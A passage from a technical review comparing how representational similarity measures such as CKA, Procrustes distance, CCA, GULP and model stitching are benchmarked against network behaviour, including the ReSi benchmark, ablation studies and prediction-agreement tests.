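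That reading is fair, with two qualifications. The 2021 evidence for Procrustes distance came mostly from BERT, which the rerun didn't include. The two studies also seem to have arranged their data differently, which could have affected how well Procrustes distance did. Ding and colleagues had more columns than images in some ResNet layers, which suggests that they flattened each image's spatial grid into one row. Balogh and Jelasity flattened the grids only for CKA. For the other two measures, they averaged each grid to a single position when two grids differed in size.

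The accuracy version of direct matching was the most consistent measure, never falling below 0.89 in the table. However, it had an advantage because its score is a classification accuracy, like the quantity it was used to predict, whereas the similarity scores were used to predict accuracy without any labels.

A measure can also have a high rank correlation without giving sensible values. On ImageNet, direct matching gave very low accuracy for the later layers of the Transformers, even when it stitched layers within the same network. Its correlation was still 0.92, because it ranked the layers in roughly the right order. Balogh and Jelasity find this combination puzzling and say it needs further work. A researcher who looked at only one such pair of layers would conclude that they were incompatible.

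Balogh and Jelasity didn't include task-loss stitching, the version of stitching that Bansal and colleagues preferred to CKA, in these tests. The results therefore can't show whether it or CKA tracks function better. Balogh and Jelasity had already rejected task-loss matching because it often failed to identify matching layers, and it would probably have done badly at specificity for the same reason.

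Probing accuracy would be a poor referee for that contest anyway. After a ResNet's last block, all that remains is to average over the positions and apply a linear classifier $W$. A 1×1 stitcher $T$ gives the same result before or after the averaging, so for averaged source activations $h$, the stitched network computes

$$W(Th)=(WT)h$$

If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, a suitable $T$ can make $WT$ equal to any linear classifier. Training the stitcher on the task is then the same as training a linear probe, so task-loss stitching at this layer would correlate perfectly with probing accuracy, apart from training noise. At earlier layers, the two measurements differ because the stitcher's output passes through the receiver's nonlinear blocks.

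### What equal accuracy can hide

A more basic objection concerns the accuracy figure itself. Klabunde and colleagues point out that reducing each network to a single performance score conceals finer differences in behaviour. If two classifiers have error rates $e$ and $e'$, the proportion of inputs on which they disagree can be anywhere in the range

$$\lvert e-e'\rvert\ \le\ \text{disagreement}\ \le\ \min(e+e',\,1)$$

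Two BERT layers whose probes are each 80% accurate could yield the same predictions on every sentence or different ones on 40% of them. Ding and colleagues' procedure records a functional difference of zero in both cases. If a measure reports a large distance for the pair that disagrees, its rank correlation falls, even though the layers do differ. Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks are an extreme case, since a probe could predict the label from either network when each digit has its own colour.

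Ding and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected correlations well below 1, because a measure should respond to every important difference while $f$ captures only one, so they looked for measures that do well across many functional quantities. Some earlier work had defined distance as the difference in probing accuracy. Ding and colleagues argued against this because a handful of probes can miss a lot. In their experiments, representations with similar probing accuracy often belonged to models with very different out-of-distribution accuracy.

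Comparing predictions avoids some of this loss. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, keeps a test against differences in accuracy but adds one that compares outputs input by input. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes the added test as a refinement of the same idea.

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, also compare predictions, and they object to choosing the probing task by hand. They define a distance that covers all linear prediction tasks up to a fixed size. For two representations $\phi$ and $\psi$ of the same inputs, scaled to the same overall size, it is

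$$d_\lambda(\phi,\psi)=\sup_{\eta}\ \Big(\mathbb E\big[(\beta_\lambda^\top\phi(x)-\gamma_\lambda^\top\psi(x))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the target to predict, and $\beta_\lambda$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ are the weights of the best linear predictors from each representation, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The distance is the largest gap between the two sets of predictions on any task. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the distance is zero only if the representations differ by at most a rotation or reflection. So two layers with equal accuracy on one task still have a nonzero distance between them if they contain different information.

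With no penalty ($\lambda=0$), this distance corresponds to CCA, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches a version of CKA.

The paper's formula for this maximum, which uses the covariance matrices of the two representations, is an upper bound, although the paper states it as an equality. For two uncorrelated representations with one unit each and $\lambda=0$, the largest possible gap is 1, while the formula gives $\sqrt2$. A small value from the formula therefore still guarantees similar predictions on every task, but a large one doesn't show that any task has a gap of that size.

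Covering all tasks also has the same problem as Harvey and colleagues' averages over random tasks, because a large gap may occur on a task nobody cares about. A hand-picked probe may miss important differences, but we know which task it tests.

Networks that match in both accuracy and CKA can still behave differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained 20 ordinary small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and 20 more with an extra objective that pushed hidden units to specialize in single digits. Both kinds had an accuracy of about 98.5% and the same CKA with the ordinary networks, 0.976. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialized ones 28.2%. The specialized networks also processed different digits through more separate groups of units.

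A benchmark based on accuracy on ordinary digits would not penalize CKA for missing these differences between the two kinds of network. However, the difference on blurred digits is small, and CKA is invariant to rotations by design, so it can't detect which individual units respond to which digit. An affine stitcher can also undo a rotation, so stitching might also have scored the two kinds as similar.

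## Testing measures against outputs, damage and known training differences

Other benchmarks compare similarity scores with the effects of damage to a network, differences between individual predictions, or differences that researchers built in through training, instead of with probing accuracy. CKA and Procrustes distance usually do better than the CCA family on these tests, but no measure does best on all of them. None of the benchmarks ranks stitching alongside the scores, so they don't show whether stitching or CKA tracks function more closely.

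### Disabling parts of a network

A probe shows what information a layer contains, but the rest of the network may not use all of it. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested this by ablation, or disabling groups of units. They measured the resulting changes in the network's performance and in what a linear decoder could read from the layer, then tested how well similarity scores tracked each.

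All the scores tracked decodability better than performance, which depends on what the network actually used. Procrustes distance and CKA beat regularized versions of CCA on average, but their lead was smaller for performance. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues accurately reports that Procrustes distance and CKA correlated more with functional similarity than CCA did, but it omits the gap between decodability and performance, which matters most here.

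A small example shows why this is hard for any score based on activations alone. Suppose two units in a layer always have the same value, 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the upper layers use only the first unit. Disabling the first unit leaves the network guessing, while disabling the second doesn't affect its output. A linear probe is 100% accurate in both cases, because the remaining unit still identifies the class. The two damaged layers are identical except for the order of their units, which similarity scores ignore, so both get the same score when compared with the intact layer (for CKA, a score of 1).

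Stitching would also fail to detect this difference. Running a damaged network is the same as stitching the damaged layer into the original network with a stitcher that changes nothing, but a fitted stitcher could copy the second unit into the first one's place and restore full accuracy. Ablation therefore tests how the upper layers use the activations as they are, while stitching tests how they could use them after a suitable linear map.

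Ablation's main weakness is that it can produce activations that the upper layers never received in training. Performance may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, and not only because information is missing. Comparing a network with a damaged copy of itself also differs from comparing two networks trained separately.

### Agreement between predictions

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Most contained altered versions of familiar images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Others introduced new tasks, such as recognizing flowers or faces. The main comparisons used the layer just before each model's final classifier.

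For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' predictions. The ground truth therefore still comes from probes, but it keeps the individual mistakes that a single accuracy figure hides. Bo and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities, the classes that models confused with each other, and the images that they got wrong. One of their measures was Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

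$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected if their errors were independent. Two classifiers with 80% accuracy would match on 68% of images by chance. If they actually match on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the average of the behavioural measures, over all pairs of models.

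| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience, is the closest of these measures to direct matching. It uses regression to predict one model's activations from the other's, then correlates the predictions with the real activations on held-out images. Bo and colleagues think it did badly because the regression is too flexible. For example, it could predict the activations of untrained networks from those of trained ones quite well. Bo and colleagues also averaged the scores from both directions, which would hide any case where one model contains the other's features but not the reverse.

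A more serious problem is that the benchmark includes untrained networks. The paper lists the sizes of 13 layers from trained models, so the other six of its 19 models are presumably untrained versions. If so, 93 of the 171 pairs include at least one untrained network. A measure could correlate well just by separating trained from untrained networks, even if it detected no differences between trained ones.

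The measures did differ greatly at this separation. Bo and colleagues used a statistic called $d'$, which compares the similarity of pairs within a group with that of pairs from different groups:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}})/2}}$$

The separation between trained and untrained models ($d'$) averaged 3.73 with Procrustes distance, 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with linear predictivity. The behavioural measures also separated these groups well, with averages of at least 1.68, but they hardly separated convolutional networks from Transformers, where their highest average was 0.61. Soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual units, reached 1.61 on that comparison, so it detected a difference in design that had little effect on behaviour.

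Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse distinctions and didn't fully explore smaller ones, such as those between networks with different random initializations. Their results are good evidence that CKA and Procrustes distance can detect the effects of training, but weaker evidence that either can identify which of two trained networks behaves more like a third.

### Prediction gaps over many tasks

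GULP, the distance that Boix-Adserà and colleagues defined by the largest gap between two representations' linear predictions, avoids choosing a particular task. It still requires a choice of $\lambda$, the penalty on large weights. For a direction with variance $v$, the penalty multiplies the prediction by

$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda}$$

so it has most effect on low-variance directions.

The earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 shows how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. Representation A has both coordinates and B has only the large one. After scaling each representation to a total variance of 1, A's small coordinate has a variance of about 0.01. If the target is that coordinate rescaled to variance 1, B can only predict zero, so the gap between the two predictions is the size of A's prediction. The GULP distance is 1 with $\lambda=0$, 0.50 with $\lambda=0.01$, and 0.01 with $\lambda=1$.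 CKA is 0.99995 in all three cases. GULP can detect the missing coordinate, but only if the researcher chooses a small enough penalty.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider this adjustability an advantage, because different values of $\lambda$ show the relationships between networks at different levels of detail. In their experiments, GULP grouped pretrained ImageNet models by design family, and the GULP distance between two independently trained networks fell as training progressed. GULP also captured how well representations generalized on new linear tasks. This last test is the most relevant to function, but it favours GULP because GULP's definition is based on linear prediction.

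In practice, researchers compute GULP with the covariance formula rather than by searching for the worst task. Harvey and colleagues show that this formula gives the average squared gap over random tasks with uncorrelated targets.

### The six tests in ReSi

*ReSi* is the broadest of these benchmarks. It applies 24 similarity measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets, covering images, language and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The first two of its six tests use the networks' outputs as ground truth, and the others use differences in training or depth.

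| Test | What the researchers compare | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten networks with different seeds | Less similarity when accuracy differs more |
| Output difference | The same ten networks | Less similarity when individual predictions differ more |
| Label randomization | Groups trained with different proportions of random labels | More similarity within groups than between them |
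| Shortcuts | Groups trained with an added cue that gives away the label to different degrees | More similarity within groups than between them |
| Augmentation | Groups trained with different amounts of altered data | More similarity within groups than between them |
| Layer order | Layers of one network | Less similarity when layers are farther apart |

To measure output differences, the researchers counted how often two networks chose different classes. They also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predicted probabilities, which can detect smaller differences. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, both may choose it, but JSD is above zero.

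The group tests rank all pairs of networks by similarity, then use the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well pairs from the same group rank above the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation. A random ranking scores about the proportion of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five such groups. A score of 0.4 is therefore near chance with two groups but well above chance with five.

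Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance, with each representation scaled to the same size, was consistently in the top half. The CCA family generally did worse than measures based on alignment, pairwise similarities or nearest neighbours. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first for vision. For each input, it lists the nearest neighbours in each of the two representations, then divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten neighbours and five are on both, the result is 5/15, or 0.33.

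The next table gives results for one network design in each field: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for language and ResNet-18 for vision. The results for accuracy, outputs and layer order are Spearman's $\rho$ values, with JSD as the measure of output difference. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Field | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | SVCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Graphs | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
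| Accuracy | Language | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | Vision | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| Outputs | Graphs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Outputs | Language | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Outputs | Vision | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | Graphs | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Random labels | Language | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
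| Random labels | Vision | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | Graphs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Shortcuts | Language | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | Vision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | Graphs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Augmentation | Language | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Augmentation | Vision | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
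| Layer order | Graphs | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Layer order | Language | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Layer order | Vision | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

In the BERT results, how well a measure performed depended heavily on the ground truth. With the same networks and the same CKA values, CKA had almost no correlation with differences in accuracy (−0.06) but a moderate one with differences in outputs (0.48). The correlations for Procrustes distance were −0.14 and 0.40, respectively. This supports the earlier objection to judging measures by accuracy alone.

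These correlations are not very precise, because ten networks give only 45 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the correlation for a measure unrelated to the outputs would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The small differences between CKA and Procrustes distance on outputs therefore don't establish which is better.

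In the shortcut test, CKA and Procrustes distance perfectly separated groups of ResNets that relied on the shortcut to different degrees. Stitching missed such a difference in Smith and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits. This doesn't show that CKA and Procrustes distance detect shortcuts better, because *ReSi* computed similarity on images with random shortcuts, whereas Smith and colleagues' stitches succeeded on images where the cue always matched the label.

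None of the five measures in the table detected shortcuts very well on BERT. Jaccard similarity scored 0.64 and CKA only 0.38, although CKA was the best measure for language overall.

Scaling also had a large effect. *ReSi* includes another version of Procrustes distance that centres the activations but keeps their original scale. On GraphSAGE, this unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18 with output differences, compared with 0.63 for the scaled version. On BERT, the unscaled version was much better at detecting random labels, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.49. Results for "Procrustes distance" may therefore not apply to a study that prepares its activations differently.

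The tests based on training also depend on assumptions about what the networks learned. Two networks trained on random labels might memorize them in quite different ways, and a measure that correctly rated them as dissimilar would then score poorly. The researchers checked that each group of networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that networks with the same behaviour can still work differently inside. Braun and colleagues proved that this is possible even in two-layer linear networks.

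### Why the CCA family does badly

The benchmarks agree fairly well that CCA is a poor guide to function, but some of them tested it under conditions where it couldn't work properly. In *ReSi*'s language tests, the researchers took BERT's activations from the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences. BERT has 768 units per layer. After centring, each unit is a vector in a space of at most 871 dimensions, so the units of two networks span two 768-dimensional subspaces of it (if no unit is redundant). These must overlap in at least

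$$768+768-871=665$$

dimensions. At least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, however different the two networks are. PWCCA weights these correlations differently, but it can't remove the problem.

This probably explains some of PWCCA's negative correlations on BERT. SVCCA discards small components before comparing the networks, which reduces the overlap, and its correlation with output differences was 0.47, compared with −0.32 for PWCCA. *ReSi* also tested GULP with $\lambda=0$, where it is equivalent to a form of CCA, and found a correlation of −0.30, close to PWCCA's. That result doesn't count against GULP with a positive penalty, the version Boix-Adserà and colleagues recommend when they criticize CCA for giving all directions equal variance.

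Bo and colleagues' study has a more severe version of the same problem. Most of their datasets contain between 160 and 1,500 images, while ten of the 13 layers they list have at least 2,048 units. Plain CCA can't distinguish between layers that have more units than there are images, so its correlation of 0.22 with behaviour may be due more to the small datasets than to CCA itself.

Too few inputs can't fully explain CCA's poor results, though. Hayne and colleagues used regularized CCA, which reduces this problem, and it still did worse on average than CKA and Procrustes distance. So the CCA family is probably weaker at tracking function, but by less than the benchmarks suggest.

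### Newer benchmarks and language models

*From Layers to Networks* used the *ReSi* models and tests to evaluate the original 24 measures and new ones that compare several layers at once. It again found that how well a measure performs depends heavily on the task. Comparing several layers is useful because two networks can differ in earlier layers, and all of *ReSi*'s tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer.

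Other recent work uses known categories as the ground truth. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well similarity measures distinguish families of models. This shows how well a measure detects differences in design, but Bo and colleagues' results suggest that design can differ a lot without much effect on behaviour. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) includes a similar test on brain scans. It compared the responses of different people's visual cortex to the same photographs, and tested whether measures rated the same region in two people as more alike than different regions. Measures that preserve geometry or the responses of individual units did better than those that allow more flexible maps, as in the paper's tests on artificial networks. A combination of measures did better than any single one.

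There is less evidence on large language models. The largest language model in *ReSi* is SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared the CKA between language models with how they behaved when they interacted. The trends were consistent across four variants of CKA and two ways of combining layers into a single score, so the result is less likely to depend on one version of the formula. But comparing CKA variants can't show whether CKA is better than Procrustes distance, CCA or stitching.

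### Why no measure wins throughout

A measure's rank can change with the ground truth because benchmarks test for different things. Suppose researchers train one network on ordinary photographs and another on both ordinary and distorted ones, and the two give identical predictions on ordinary photographs. A good measure should rate the networks as similar in a test based on those predictions, but as different in a test of augmentation. If both tests use the same activations, no score can meet both requirements.

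PWCCA had the most uneven results. It did best in Ding and colleagues' HANS test of misleading sentence pairs, but its correlation with BERT's outputs in *ReSi* was negative. It also ordered BERT's layers perfectly but largely failed to order ResNet-18's. Procrustes distance came first in Bo and colleagues' comparison and did fairly well throughout *ReSi*, but did badly on some Transformers in Balogh and Jelasity's rerun. CKA had the best record on language models in *ReSi*, but was poor at detecting shortcuts in them.

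Even a perfect measure of representational similarity wouldn't exactly match how similar models' outputs are. Almudévar and Ortega showed that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. Bo and colleagues think a measure shouldn't give high scores to models that behave very differently, but they accept low scores for models that produce the same behaviour in different ways internally.

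*ReSi* includes linear regression between representations, which is the error part of direct matching. It doesn't insert the fitted map into a network and measure accuracy, so it doesn't test stitching. The small BERT sample also hurts the regression scores, and their correlation with output differences on that sample was only 0.02.

A fair test of stitching in *ReSi* would have to use earlier layers, because task-loss stitching at the last hidden layer amounts to training a linear probe. *ReSi* uses the last layer because the network's predictions come directly from it, which makes it possible to check whether a model has learned a shortcut. Using an earlier layer would require a probe or some other test to establish the ground truth. Comparing ten networks would also require 90 stitchers per layer, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs.
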